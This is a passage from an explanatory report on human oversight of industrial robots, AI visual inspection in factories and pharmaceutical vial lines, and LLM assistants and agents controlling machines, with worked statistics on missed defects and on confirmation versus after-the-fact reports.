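It is less clear which systems the special rules cover. The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation does not explicitly define self-evolving behaviour in technical terms, and that the term covers more than many technologists might expect. A safety sensor that keeps learning in the factory seems clearly covered. A model that developers train once and then leave unchanged is harder to classify, although proving its reliability involves most of the same difficulties.

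In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI removed most of the overlap between the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. AI with a safety function in a machine could have fallen under both, but the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework. The Commission must add requirements to it that are equivalent to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms that the January 2027 date still stands, but cautions that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Dealers may continue to sell machines that manufacturers put on the market under the old directive before that date.

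### Harmless movements with the wrong result

All these safety functions protect people from injury, but they do not prevent a robot from putting a dented kettle body on the stack of good ones or picking up a handle meant for another model. In both cases the arm stays within its limits for speed, force and distance, so the safety controller does not stop it. Requiring the robot to stay within a defined task does not help much either, because picking up handles is part of that task.

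Better safety functions therefore do not make a robot's work more accurate. A plant needs other checks for that, such as a sensor in the gripper, a camera at the next station or a worker who notices the wrong handle while fitting it. The worker may be the last check without knowing it. If the robot has worked overnight, it may have sorted hundreds of parts wrongly before anyone looks.

Ding and colleagues point out that interrupting a robot while it is handling an object may leave the workpiece in an uncertain state. Somebody then has to find out whether the part is still usable before restarting the line. That person makes a real final decision about a product, but the decision arises only because the plant's robot stops for people.

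### Lifting, sewing and assembly before and after

EU-OSHA's *Automating Physical Tasks Using AI-Based Systems in the Workplace* describes how robots changed the work at three companies. At a supplier of automotive and industrial technology in Slovenia, workers used to lift parts weighing 2.5 to 3.5 kg during production and quality control. A cobot now does this 600 to 700 times a day, lifting a total of 1.5 to 2.5 tonnes. It takes a part from the line, a worker checks it, and the cobot puts it on a storage pallet. A program controls the lifting, so the worker now judges the part rather than the movement.

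At a car-parts factory in Portugal, a cobot took over sewing bags. A worker supplies the material and starts the cycle. The cobot sews the bag and does a first check of the seams, then the worker does further checks and assembly while the cobot sews the next bag. Workers could still use a manual sewing machine for the first week, after which the company removed it. Workers who used to spend eight hours at one station now rotate every two hours. Some were reluctant to use the cobot at first because they worried about safety, but the company says these concerns faded with experience.

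Work changed more deeply at the German plant. One worker used to make a product from start to finish. Robots now do part of this work, leaving workers with around 60% of it and some side tasks. At some stations, a cobot holds the workpiece so that a skilled worker can assemble or inspect it without strain. EU-OSHA found that productivity had increased, but that some workers felt more pressure to perform. The plant also struggled to find enough specialists to deal with robot faults.

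In all three cases, workers lost physical tasks and kept or gained checking tasks. It is uncertain how typical this is. Heinold and colleagues, who did the underlying research, found the companies through desk research and interviewed staff at nine that agreed to take part. Companies with bad experiences may have been less willing to agree.

### Humanoids and the problem of stopping

Cutting the power makes most robots safer, but a walking humanoid would fall over, possibly onto a person. Its control policy has to keep working to bring it to a balanced standstill. The emergency stop therefore depends on software that engineers normally keep out of safety functions. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap" and note that no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids exists yet.

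Their humanoid took between 0.3 and 1 second to stop, partly because a robot with one foot in the air has to finish its step first. They put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, including detection and communication. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m, nearly three times as far as in the earlier example with a robot arm. They also cut the connection to the robot 12 times, and each time it came to a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging but far from proof that the robot stops reliably, because one that fell in one of every five stops would still have about a 7% chance of staying upright 12 times in a row.

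Car makers have nevertheless begun to use humanoid robots in production. In 2025, one called Figure 02 worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg in the United States. It positioned sheet-metal parts for welding, a task that BMW Group describes as physically exhausting. According to BMW, it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours over ten months and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Those hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays.

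Figure, the robot's manufacturer, gives more detail in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. In this job, a worker usually takes the parts from racks or bins and places them on a fixture, and conventional robots then weld them. Figure 02 had to load three parts to within 5 mm, and the whole cycle was supposed to take 84 seconds. The published totals imply an average of one load every 150 seconds, although the robot may have spent some of that time waiting for the line.

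People did not approve each placement, but stepped in during a shift if something went wrong. Figure counted an intervention whenever somebody had to pause or reset the robot. It aimed for no interventions per shift and correct loading in more than 99% of cycles, but does not report the rates it achieved. At the average pace, a ten-hour shift has 240 loads, so a robot that met the accuracy target could still get one or two wrong.

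BMW has since moved on to other tasks. It planned to start a pilot in Leipzig in summer 2026 with AEON, a wheeled humanoid, in battery assembly and component manufacturing. In Spartanburg, the newer Figure 03 is to pick unsorted parts from large containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order assembly workers need them, according to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. If it puts a part in the wrong place on the trolley, no safety function will respond, and the first person able to notice may be the worker about to fit that part to a car.

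## AI inspection of products and the accept or reject decision

A robot's safety functions don't detect product defects, such as a dent in a kettle, so a plant has to inspect its products to find them. In many plants, a camera and a trained model now do most of the inspection, and a worker decides only about the items the model flags. This saves a lot of labour, but it also limits which defects a person can catch.

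### From camera image to verdict

To inspect a kettle for dents, a factory can light its body from a low angle, so that any dent casts a shadow, and photograph it. An AI model turns the image into one or more scores, and a program compares each score with a confidence threshold. If a score is above the threshold, the program might mark the spot on a screen, sound an alert or push the kettle off the line. If there is a human reviewer, they then decide whether to accept or reject the kettle.

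Training on labelled pictures works well if developers have plenty of examples, but a good production line makes few defective items to photograph. One way around this is to train on good items only. Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, did so for strips of five liquid-filled plastic vials. Their model compresses each small section of an image into 64 numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. Because it has practised only on good vials, it tends to rebuild a black speck badly. The score is

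*score* = 1 − *similarity*,

where *similarity* is a standard measure that equals 1 if the original and rebuilt pictures are identical. In the final test, the thresholds ranged from about 0.013 to 0.046, depending on the part of the vial.

The system divides three photographs of a strip into 60 sections and rejects the whole strip if any section scores too high. This rule catches more defects but also causes many more false alarms. If each section of a good strip had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the system would reject about 6% of good strips. Ferrari and colleagues therefore had to retune the thresholds for whole strips. They needed some defective strips to do this, so training a model only on good items doesn't remove the need for examples of defects.

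Glare causes errors because a reflection can look like a scratch or hide one. New product variants also cause errors because an unfamiliar button or colour may resemble a defect. Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023) note in *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* that developers still build inspection systems for particular products and have no universal one.

Rare defects are difficult for both kinds of model. A model trained on labelled defects may have had only a few examples of cracks to learn from, while a model trained on good items sometimes reproduces the defect when it reconstructs the image, which keeps the anomaly score low. Human labels can also be wrong. In experiments that Rožanec and colleagues describe, people labelled images less accurately over time, which the researchers attributed to fatigue.

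### The Silverline pilot

Silverline, a kitchen-appliance maker in Turkey, tried AI inspection on an active assembly line for cooker hoods. Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026) carried out the pilot for the technology firm Teknopar in an EU-funded project and describe it in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*.

A security camera tracks each hood along the conveyor. When a hood has stood still for more than three seconds in front of the first robot, a UR 10e cobot, the robot moves a second camera and a ring of lights over the hood's glass and metal surfaces. About half a second after each image, a trained model marks suspected defects on the operator's screen and sounds an alert. The second robot, a Comau Racer-5, performs functional tests, and other equipment checks electrical safety and records the sound of the hood. The operator keeps the authority to accept or reject the hood.

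At first, the factory's overhead lights caused reflections and shadows that worsened the model's results. The team added and repositioned lights, fitted a polarising filter to the camera and retrained the model on images taken under the new lighting. Its accuracy then reached about 85%. Most of the remaining errors were false alarms on white hoods, where the model classified the backlit icons on the buttons as surface defects.

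| Measure | Before | With the AI and robots |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time per hood | 82 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Operators at the final control station | 3 | 1 |
| Resource efficiency of the station | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Operators' confidence in their own ability to do the job | 5.13 | 4.95 |
| Operators' readiness to use new technology | 3.18 | 2.88 |

Eye-tracking showed that operators looked at the hood 82% fewer times during inspection. (The paper's abstract calls this an 82% reduction in viewing time, which is a different measure.) Operators also reported significantly lower mental demand (p = 0.005), but the fall in time pressure was not statistically significant. In interviews, operators welcomed the reduced noise and physical effort, but several felt less directly engaged and were cautious about delegating quality decisions to the AI. Looking at the hood less could explain both the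 lower mental demand and the weaker engagement. The paper does not report how many operators took part, so it is hard to judge how reliable these results are.

Ünal and colleagues considered 85% accuracy acceptable for the pilot because the operator visually verifies every flagged region. This is reasonable for false alarms, which made up most of the errors, and a scratched cooker hood is unlikely to hurt anyone. But the argument does not cover defects that the model fails to flag, and the paper gives no rate for those.

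That rate could be high even if most errors are false alarms. Suppose the model inspects 1,000 hoods, 30 of them defective, and classifies 850 correctly. If 135 of its 150 errors are false alarms, the other 15 are missed defects, half of the 30 defective hoods. An operator could still notice these by looking over the whole hood, but the team designed the system to relieve operators of that scanning, and the eye-tracking result suggests that operators did much less of it.

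### Why reviewing flagged items cannot recover missed defects

A much better model has the same problem. Suppose a plant makes 10,000 items, 100 of them defective, and its model catches 93% of the defective items and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones.

| | Defective | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 93 | 198 | 291 |
| Passed without review | 7 | 9,702 | 9,709 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

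A perfect reviewer rejects the 93 defective items and returns the 198 good ones to the line. The other seven defective items never reach the reviewer, so more skill, time or authority would not help the reviewer catch them. Returning the good items accounts for the entire rise in balanced accuracy, from 95.5% to 96.5%.

Real reviewers also make mistakes, and one who accepts 5% of the flagged defective items lets through about five more, raising the total number of missed defects from seven to around 12. If the plant had scrapped all 291 flagged items without review, it would have lost 198 good items but let through only seven defective ones. Reviewing flagged items therefore saves good products but cannot reduce the number of missed defects below the number the model misses.

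Reviewing every item could catch some of the defects the AI misses, but at five seconds per item, it would take almost 14 hours for all 10,000 items, compared with about 24 minutes for the 291 flagged ones. Inspectors would spend the additional 13 and a half hours on items of which only one in 1,387 is defective. If they spot 80% of the defects among these items, they will find five or six, or one for about every 2.4 hours of work. Few firms would spend that long to find a dented kettle, although they might to find glass in an injection. An 80% detection rate may also be optimistic for people looking for something so rare.

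Lowering the threshold often takes less time. If the model then caught 98% of the defective items and wrongly flagged 8% of the good ones, the reviewer would check 890 items in about 74 minutes, and only two defects would escape. This works only if the defective items it had been missing score higher than most good ones. When glare hides a scratch completely, the item's score may be too low for any practical threshold to flag it.

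Another option, which Rožanec and colleagues propose, is to send a person the items the model is unsure about. They warn that the same score can mean different things in different models. Before a plant can treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of a defect, developers have to calibrate the model by adjusting its scores to match how often it is right.

EU-OSHA's *Cognitive and Physical Automation in a Sawmill Production Line (ID2)* describes a Swedish sawmill where a 3D camera scans the boards and software decides whether each is good enough. A robot moves the rejected boards to a shelf for scrap. In a conventional sawmill, an operator beside the conveyor has to judge each board instantly as it passes at over a metre per second. In the Swedish mill, if the software is uncertain, it stops the line and control-room staff decide. Staff can therefore catch some defects that the software would otherwise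 pass, but not those in boards it wrongly passes with high confidence. Workers can also adjust the tolerances for what to scrap, which affects many more boards than any single approval.

### Specks and cracks in injectable medicines

A missed defect can do more harm in a vial of injectable medicine than in a plank of wood. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Inspection of Injectable Products for Visible Particulates* (2021) lists infections, inflammation and blocked blood vessels among the reported harms from visible particles. *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection* (Gassenbauer, 2025) reports that visible particles accounted for 33% of the agency's recall notices for sterile injectable drugs between 2017 and 2021.

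The particles may be bits of glass, metal, rubber or plastic, or fibres and dust. They drift through the liquid when an inspector swirls the vial. Pale particles show up best against black and dark ones against white, so in the standard manual method the inspector views the vial for five seconds against each background, without magnification. Air bubbles are harmless here, but they also drift, and a small one can look much like a particle. A crack appears as a fine line that moves with the glass. It may be harder to notice than a large speck, but it can let microbes into a sterile product.

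US rules require firms to inspect every container and reject any found to contain visible particles. But people cannot detect every particle. Gassenbauer cites a detection rate of about 4% for a particle 50 micrometres across, roughly as wide as a fine human hair, in a 10 ml vial of clear liquid. Manual inspection is also slow. At ten seconds each, inspecting 10,000 vials takes nearly 28 hours, and some batches contain several hundred thousand.

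Inspection machines move containers past cameras, and software decides which to reject. In 2023, around half of 172 manufacturing sites in an industry survey still inspected by hand. At the pharmaceutical company Aspen's plant in Notre-Dame-de-Bondeville, France, employees used to pick up each ampoule and check it from all sides, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Deep learning-based inspection* (2026).

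### Qualifying a machine against human inspectors

EU rules for sterile medicines require automated inspection to be at least as good as manual inspection, and the draft EU annex on AI would require models to perform no worse than the process they replace. Many firms make this comparison with a method that Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner published in 1980. The method treats the detection of each defect as a probability, because an inspector may reject a vial once and accept it another time.

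According to A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023), the drug maker LEO Pharma used the method for a machine at its site in Vernouillet, France. The firm prepared a test kit in which 10% of the units contained particles of various materials and sizes. Five inspectors each examined the whole kit ten times, giving 50 results per unit. Units that they rejected at least 70% of the time formed the "reject zone". The human score was the average detection rate in that zone. The machine then inspected the kit 50 times, and its average for those units had to be at least as high.

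In the invented example below, the reject zone contains three units.

| Unit | Inspectors' detection rate | Machine's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large rubber particle | 96% | 100% |
| Glass splinter | 90% | 60% |
| Steel particle | 72% | 100% |
| Average | 86% | 86.7% |

The machine passes the test even though it misses the glass splinter four times as often as the inspectors. A firm could prevent this by setting a separate minimum detection rate for each type of defect. The test also gives no credit for finding small particles outside the reject zone, which people usually miss.

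A high detection rate can also be misleading if the machine rejects defective units for the wrong reason. LEO Pharma's product contains harmless bubbles, so the machine might have rejected a defective unit because of a bubble and missed the particle next to it. To rule this out, staff had to check the images of rejected units, and the first tests produced around 4,000 image sequences. The firm then used statistical tables to work out how many runs it needed. In an example with 80 units in the reject zone and a detection rate of 88% for both people and machine, it needed 12 runs.

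Ferrari and colleagues used a different pass rule in their test of the vial strips. The machine inspected 141 defective and 120 good strips ten times each, and a strip counted as correctly classified if the machine was right at least seven times. It classified about 96% of one group and 97% of the other correctly. The paper is unclear about which figure belongs to which group, but either way the machine failed on about five of the 141 defective strips.

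This rule is less demanding than normal production, where each strip may go through only once. A machine that detects a certain defect 80% of the time has an 88% chance of passing the test for that defect, but in production it misses one such defect in five.

More than half of the units in this kit were defective, whereas the FDA draft recommends no more than 10 to 20%. The share of defective units does not affect the detection rate of a machine with fixed thresholds, but it can affect a person's, because inspectors who expect many defects may look harder or reject more of the doubtful units. A kit with many defects could therefore make the human benchmark unrealistically high or low.

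### What deep learning changed

Conventional inspection machines follow a "recipe" instead of using a trained model. Vision engineers write one for each product and machine, with rules about features such as the size, contrast and shape of a spot. To avoid missing particles, engineers often have to set the rules so strictly that the machine also rejects vials with bubbles or reflections.

Deep learning, which trains models with many layers of adjustable numbers, can use subtler differences to tell a bubble from a particle. Amgen, a biotechnology company, added it to a 2015 syringe inspection machine in Juncos, Puerto Rico, according to Packaging Connections' *Amgen Invests in AI-Assisted Packaging Inspection*. The machine's manufacturer, Syntegon, says that particle detection rose by 70% and false detections fell by 60%, but these figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates.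 A 70% increase could mean that the machine went from detecting 50% of particles to 85%, or from 10% to 17%.

In *Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products* (2023), Veillon, Shabushnig and colleagues report that studies have found better detection and fewer false rejects with machine learning than with conventional tools. The group includes specialists from GSK, Novo Nordisk, Genentech and Amgen, and from equipment and software suppliers. They argue that firms can keep their current qualification strategies if they freeze the model, so that it stops learning before the qualification tests and stays the same in production.

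Freezing the model makes the test results relevant to production only if the test kit resembles real products. According to *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)*, an industry guidance page, this matters more for AI than for conventional rules. Firms often have too few real defects, so they make artificial ones. A model may learn to recognise a peculiarity of the artificial defects, such as the dullness of plaster used to imitate freeze-dried medicine. It could then do very well in a test with similar imitations and badly on the line. The qualification method can therefore stay the same, but the kit may need more care. The page describes qualification as a snapshot and gives more weight to continuous monitoring. Staff typically check that the machine is working properly before and after each batch.

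Deep learning can also show a reviewer where to look. On the vial line, the operator's screen displays a heatmap that highlights the most unusual areas of each rejected item. The operator gets no heatmap for a strip that the machine has passed. Researchers ran an experiment at Siemens to test whether heatmaps help factory workers judge products.

### What inspectors do with rejected vials

When a machine rejects too many good vials, some firms have trained inspectors examine the rejects again and return the good ones to the batch. *Automated Visual Inspection*, another industry guidance page, warns that an inspector may pass a defective vial. It adds that the FDA could regard the practice as "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until the product passes.

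A second look by an inspector can also cancel out the machine's main advantage. If the machine finds a 50-micrometre particle that an inspector has a 4% chance of seeing, the inspector will pass the vial 96% of the time. This may still be acceptable under the FDA draft, which allows for particles so near the limit of visibility that people are unlikely to detect them. The risk is greater for a larger particle that inspectors catch 70% of the time, because they would still pass 30% of those vials.

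Non-binding US pharmacopoeia guidance allows a second inspection in some circumstances. Gassenbauer explains that the firm needs an identifiable cause for the high false-reject rate, such as air bubbles. The machine puts uncertain vials in a separate channel, and inspectors may then examine them for longer than usual, which gives them a better chance of seeing what the machine detected. Without such a procedure, treating the machine's rejection as final is safer for patients, although the firm loses some good vials.

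People also check a sample of the vials that the machine has accepted. Firms mostly do this by hand because inspectors are better than machines at noticing new or unexpected defects. If the 10,000 items in the earlier example were vials, a random sample of 300 accepted vials would have only about a 20% chance of including any of the seven defective ones. If the machine had malfunctioned and accepted all 100 defective vials, the chance would be about 95%. The sample is therefore much better at revealing a faulty machine than at finding the few defective vials that a working machine misses.

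## Assistants and plain-language control on the factory floor

An inspection model gives every kettle the same kind of score, but a worker can ask an assistant almost anything. If the kettle press stops with a fault code, an assistant might explain the code from the manual, recommend replacing a pressure sensor, or restart the press.

Much of the published evidence on these three uses comes from experiments. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications on industrial agents built on LLMs and similar models. An agent chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. Three quarters of the publications described prototypes or early validation, and only 9% came close to regular use. The review probably understates commercial use, since suppliers can sell an assistant without publishing research about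 it.

### How a manual page becomes an answer

An LLM's training data usually contains little about a particular plant's machines, so many assistants look up relevant text before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *FactoryLLM* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version.

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the manuals into passages of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or very roughly 750 words. Neighbouring passages overlap by 200 tokens, so an instruction cut off at the end of one may appear whole in the next. The software then converts each passage into a list of numbers, chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a technician types a question, the software converts it the same way and picks the ten passages with the closest numbers. The LLM receives the question and these passages and writes an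 answer. If the search finds nothing relevant, the technician gets a standard message instead.

Pulse and colleagues tested three LLMs with 30 questions about a self-driving transport vehicle and its control software, whose manuals total about 600 pages. All three scored above 0.88 out of 1 for groundedness, which measures how well the retrieved passages support an answer. Other LLMs scored the answers, without reference answers from experts.

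An answer can be grounded in the manual and still be wrong. Suppose the plant fits a new pump to the kettle press, and the maximum hydraulic pressure falls from 180 to 160 bar. An engineer adds the new manual page to the assistant, but nobody removes the old one. The pages differ only in that number, so the search may well return both, or only the old one. If the LLM answers "180 bar", the old manual page supports it. The standard message does not help here because the search found a relevant page.

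The plant could prevent this error by deleting superseded pages, or by recording which machine each page covers and when it is valid, so that the search can skip outdated ones. Showing the technician the source page and its date, rather than only "180 bar", also helps, because the technician may notice that the page is older than the pump and doubt the figure.

Retrieval can also bring in text about a different problem. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Task Automation in Manufacturing Services* (Wulf and Meierhofer, 2025) describes a small test, with older models, of searching records of technical support requests. The retrieved passages always came from the right record when the search returned one per question, but only 87% did when it returned three. Retrieving more text makes the right passage more likely to be included, but it also gives the LLM more irrelevant text to mix into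 its answer. According to Pulse and colleagues, the developers of a maintenance chatbot at Bosch found that standard search had low precision on maintenance questions, and added a map of how concepts in the documents relate.

Some assistants let the LLM decide whether to search. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested four LLMs on problems from a real air-handling plant in South Korea. When the plant's documents were available only through a search tool, the LLMs used it in 21 of 108 trials. They scored 0.60 on average, compared with 0.78 when the researchers put a prepared description of the plant in the prompt. The LLMs also rarely searched the journal where operators had recorded lessons from earlier incidents. A technician may reasonably assume that an assistant connected to the journal has searched it, so the screen should show which records, if any, the assistant used.

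### A voice assistant in a Whirlpool laboratory

Few evaluations involve the people who would use the assistant at work, and those that do are often small. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), three workers rated an equipment-manual assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States on its answers to six questions.

*Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* (Bousdekis, Foosherian and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer evaluation at the appliance maker Whirlpool, where testers take finished products from stock and try them out as a customer would. The testers used a voice assistant that guided them through each test, with more detail for novices than for experts. They could report a defect by voice and get suggestions for recording it. They could also ask which defects were most common or how many defective orders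 to expect the next day.

This assistant matched each request to one of a fixed set of purposes that developers had defined. It did not use an LLM, so it could misidentify a tester's request but could not generate a made-up test procedure. In September 2023 it identified the purpose correctly in 95.3% of 402 conversation turns and got about 19 wrong. The developers had already removed unusual words, simplified sentences and added selection buttons to reach this level.

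Two supervisors and four operators took part in the final evaluation. They reported little mental demand or effort, and all six gave the voice functions at least 80 points out of 100. They differed more on the system as a whole, which two rated excellent, two good and two poor.

Testers liked having their hands free while the assistant found information. But they also had to handle a tablet, which interrupted the work, so the project team concluded that a headset and a large fixed touchscreen would be better. The test checklists were another problem because they contained incorrect words, repetition and long sentences, which the assistant passed on to the testers. Better speech recognition would not have fixed this, just as it would not fix an outdated manual page.

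Some users also worried that novices who always receive the next step from the assistant might become passive and never learn to do a test without it. The evaluation did not compare the testers with colleagues working without the assistant, so it cannot show whether this worry is justified, or whether the assistant helped testers find more defects or work faster. Wulf and Meierhofer cite a more favourable laboratory experiment by Colabianchi and colleagues, in which an LLM-based assistant that guided people through assembling a box reduced their mental load and improved the quality of their work.

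### From answers to recommendations

To recommend a repair, an assistant often has to collect and compare several measurements. Researchers from the University of Michigan and General Motors tested this step in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026). They used data from ultrasonic welding, which joins battery parts by pressing and vibrating them together. An existing monitoring system estimates the welding tool's wear from sensor data, and the researchers asked six LLMs questions such as which of eight welds showed the most tool wear.

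The share of correct answers ranged from 39% for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to 100% for three Anthropic models. In all 15 failures that the researchers traced, the monitoring system had returned the right values and the LLM had collected or combined them badly. For example, GPT-4.1 sometimes loaded all eight welds in a row, but the monitoring software kept only the last one in memory. The model then read that weld's values and named the first weld on the list. When the researchers allowed only one request at a time, GPT-4.1 got all 60 answers right, up from 25.

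Ajenifujah and colleagues point out that a technician has no reason to question such an answer, because the first weld is as plausible as any other. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contrary evidence, makes the technician even less likely to question it. A screen listing the wear value retrieved for each weld would help, because the technician would see that seven of the eight rows were empty. An LLM drafting a quality document in a pharmaceutical plant could similarly miss a record.

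Even an LLM that collects every value correctly passes on the monitoring system's errors. In tests under conditions missing from its training data, this system classified tool wear correctly in 92% of cases but the condition of the metal surface in only 57%. The study counted an LLM's answer as correct if it matched the monitoring system's output, even if that output was wrong about the weld. Ajenifujah and colleagues also note that a short conventional program answers all their questions exactly. For a question that technicians ask every day, a button that runs such a program is cheaper and more reliable than an LLM.

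Recommendations can also depend on how someone words a question. Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, used multiple-choice questions that link machine faults to sensor readings, such as which sensor best reveals a fault in a motor's rotor winding. A small LLM with extra training on similar questions answered 88% correctly. When the researchers reworded questions, shuffled and relabelled the options, and added misleading ones, its accuracy fell to 43% and 41% on two altered versions of the test. The original score evidently depended heavily on the test's format, and technicians will word their questions in even more ways.

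These assistants only advise, so a technician can inspect the welding tool or take another measurement before replacing a part. The technician loses this chance to check first when the assistant can change the machine directly.

### Fifty commands to a machine controller

In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg connected LLMs to a Siemens machine controller so that operators could type or say what they want instead of searching through touchscreen menus. The test controller had four settings: motor speed, temperature and two text fields.

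The LLM could use three tools. The read tool retrieves the current value of a setting, the write tool replaces it with a new value, and the adjust tool changes it by an amount or percentage. Conventional code inside the adjust tool calculates the new value, so the LLM only has to choose the right tool and fill in the setting and the amount.

The researchers generated 50 commands with an LLM and checked them themselves. Fifteen commands changed one setting, 15 changed two, 10 changed three and 10 changed all four. A command counted as correct only if every setting ended up right. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano carried out 96% of the commands correctly, and GPT-5 mini 98%. Two open-weight models, which a plant can run on its own computers, each scored 90%.

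Across the five models, 15 of the 250 attempts failed. The most common cause was a missing minus sign. When told to reduce the speed by 10, GPT-5 passed 10 instead of −10 to the adjust tool, so the speed rose by 10. Separate tools for raising and lowering a value might prevent some of these errors, although an LLM could still choose the wrong one.

GPT-5 mini's only failure was asking the user to confirm its interpretation of a command that changed several settings. The researchers counted any such question as an error, which makes sense when testing whether LLMs can carry out commands unaided. But on a real machine, asking may be the best response to an unclear command, so a plant that chose its model by this score could favour one that guesses.

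All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer of these errors. However, the researchers typed the commands, so the test did not cover speech recognition errors, which matter in a factory because a spoken "fifteen" might become "fifty".

### Confirmation before a change or a report afterwards

Hofmann and colleagues then transferred the system to an industrial machine in which a robot sprays a polymer coating onto bundles of wire. If an operator says, "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed", software transcribes the sentence and an LLM selects tools, which raise the speed and start the coating. The LLM then writes a reply, and the operator hears that the machine has increased the speed by 20% and started the process.

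The operator chooses the goal but does not review the LLM's interpretation before it takes effect. By the definitions used earlier, this is supervision, not human-in-the-loop, even though a person started the process. The researchers mention that developers could add a human approval step. The controller already stores the current, minimum and maximum value of each setting, so a confirmation screen could show the old value, the new value and the permitted range without new sensors.

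The table shows both approaches applied to errors from the Erlangen test, assuming a starting speed of 100 and a permitted range of 20 to 150.

| Command | Error | Times observed | Speed when the report arrives | Confirmation screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce speed by 10 | Missing minus sign | 9 | 110 | 100 → 110, although the operator asked for less |
| Increase speed by 20 | Tool runs twice | 3 | 140 | 100 → 120, then a second request for 120 → 140 |
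| Drop speed 5 | "Drop" treated as "set to" | 2 | 5 | 100 → 5, which the program blocks as out of range |
| Adjust speed to 30 | Value added instead of set | 1 | 130 | 100 → 130, although the operator asked for 30 |

With a report afterwards, the operator can only try to reverse these errors, not prevent them. That may be enough for a temperature that rises slowly, but not for a coating that the robot has already sprayed. An automatic range check stops only the drop to 5, because 110, 130 and 140 are all permitted speeds. With the confirmation screen, an attentive operator could stop all four errors and could also catch "fifty" in place of "fifteen", but the screen gives no warning if the operator asked for an unsuitable speed in the first place.

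Confirmation works better here than in many other reviews because the operator already knows what the result should be. The operator only has to compare two numbers with a command given seconds earlier, whereas an inspector has to work out whether a kettle has a dent.

This advantage depends on a conventional program reading the old value from the controller and calculating the new one from the exact instruction it will carry out. If the LLM writes the confirmation, the text could describe the requested reduction while the instruction raises the speed. The spoken report on the coating machine has this weakness, because the LLM writes it from the operator's request as well as the tools' results.

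Confirming every command also takes time. If a model is right 96% of the time, 24 out of 25 commands are correct, and operators may start to confirm them out of habit. A plant could require fewer confirmations by letting the software make small, reversible changes within preset limits and asking operators to confirm only large changes and process starts.

### Approval points for agents that plan several steps

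An operator who says "reduce speed by 10" has chosen the action, but an agent might instead receive a production order and work out dozens of actions itself. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated factory that puts wooden blocks on plates, inspects them and sends them out. It compares three ways of organising the agents on nine tasks, with ten attempts at each. A single agent for the whole factory and a group of agents messaging each other each completed 93% of attempts, while a group with a coordinator completed 87%.

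The hardest tasks involved hidden faults, such as a conveyor that reported moving a plate that had not moved. The coordinator found a way around the broken section in all ten attempts, and the single agent did so in four. On another task, one assembly station held only defective blocks. The coordinator failed in eight of ten attempts, often sending plates back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out.

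For real factories, Köhle and colleagues suggest that agents could write a production program and test it in simulation, and an engineer would then approve it before it runs on any hardware. The engineer can study the whole program without keeping a machine waiting, and the approved program does the same thing every time. However, a fixed program cannot respond to a fault that nobody anticipated, and handling such faults is one of the main reasons for using agents.

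*An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (2026) also places the human check at the end of the design stage. A user can inspect a report on the finished controller and confirm its settings, but the workflow allows AI agents to do the assessment instead.

Another option is to let the agent work and pause it only before particularly risky actions. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives restarting a safety-critical industrial process as an example. The agent continues only if a person approves. A refusal ends the action, and if nobody answers in time, the system cancels it or keeps it on hold. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, likewise expects people to remain necessary in safety-critical conditions.

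In some designs, software performs the check instead. The agent in *OperAItor* (2026) can propose new targets for a chemical process but cannot change the thresholds that trigger protection or bypass the safety system. In the simulated chemical plant in Alhazmi's *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), a program checks the size of each proposed change, then simulates the next six hours with and without it. The program blocks changes that would cause an emergency shutdown or bring one forward. The agent may revise a rejected proposal once. If the revision is also rejected, the plant carries on unchanged.

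The agents stabilised the plant after almost every disturbance that had shut it down under basic automatic control. In one of the remaining failures, a series of changes each passed the check but together destabilised the liquid level in one vessel. A person who approves one step at a time could easily make the same mistake. The simulation also had perfect information about the state of the plant, which no real control room has.

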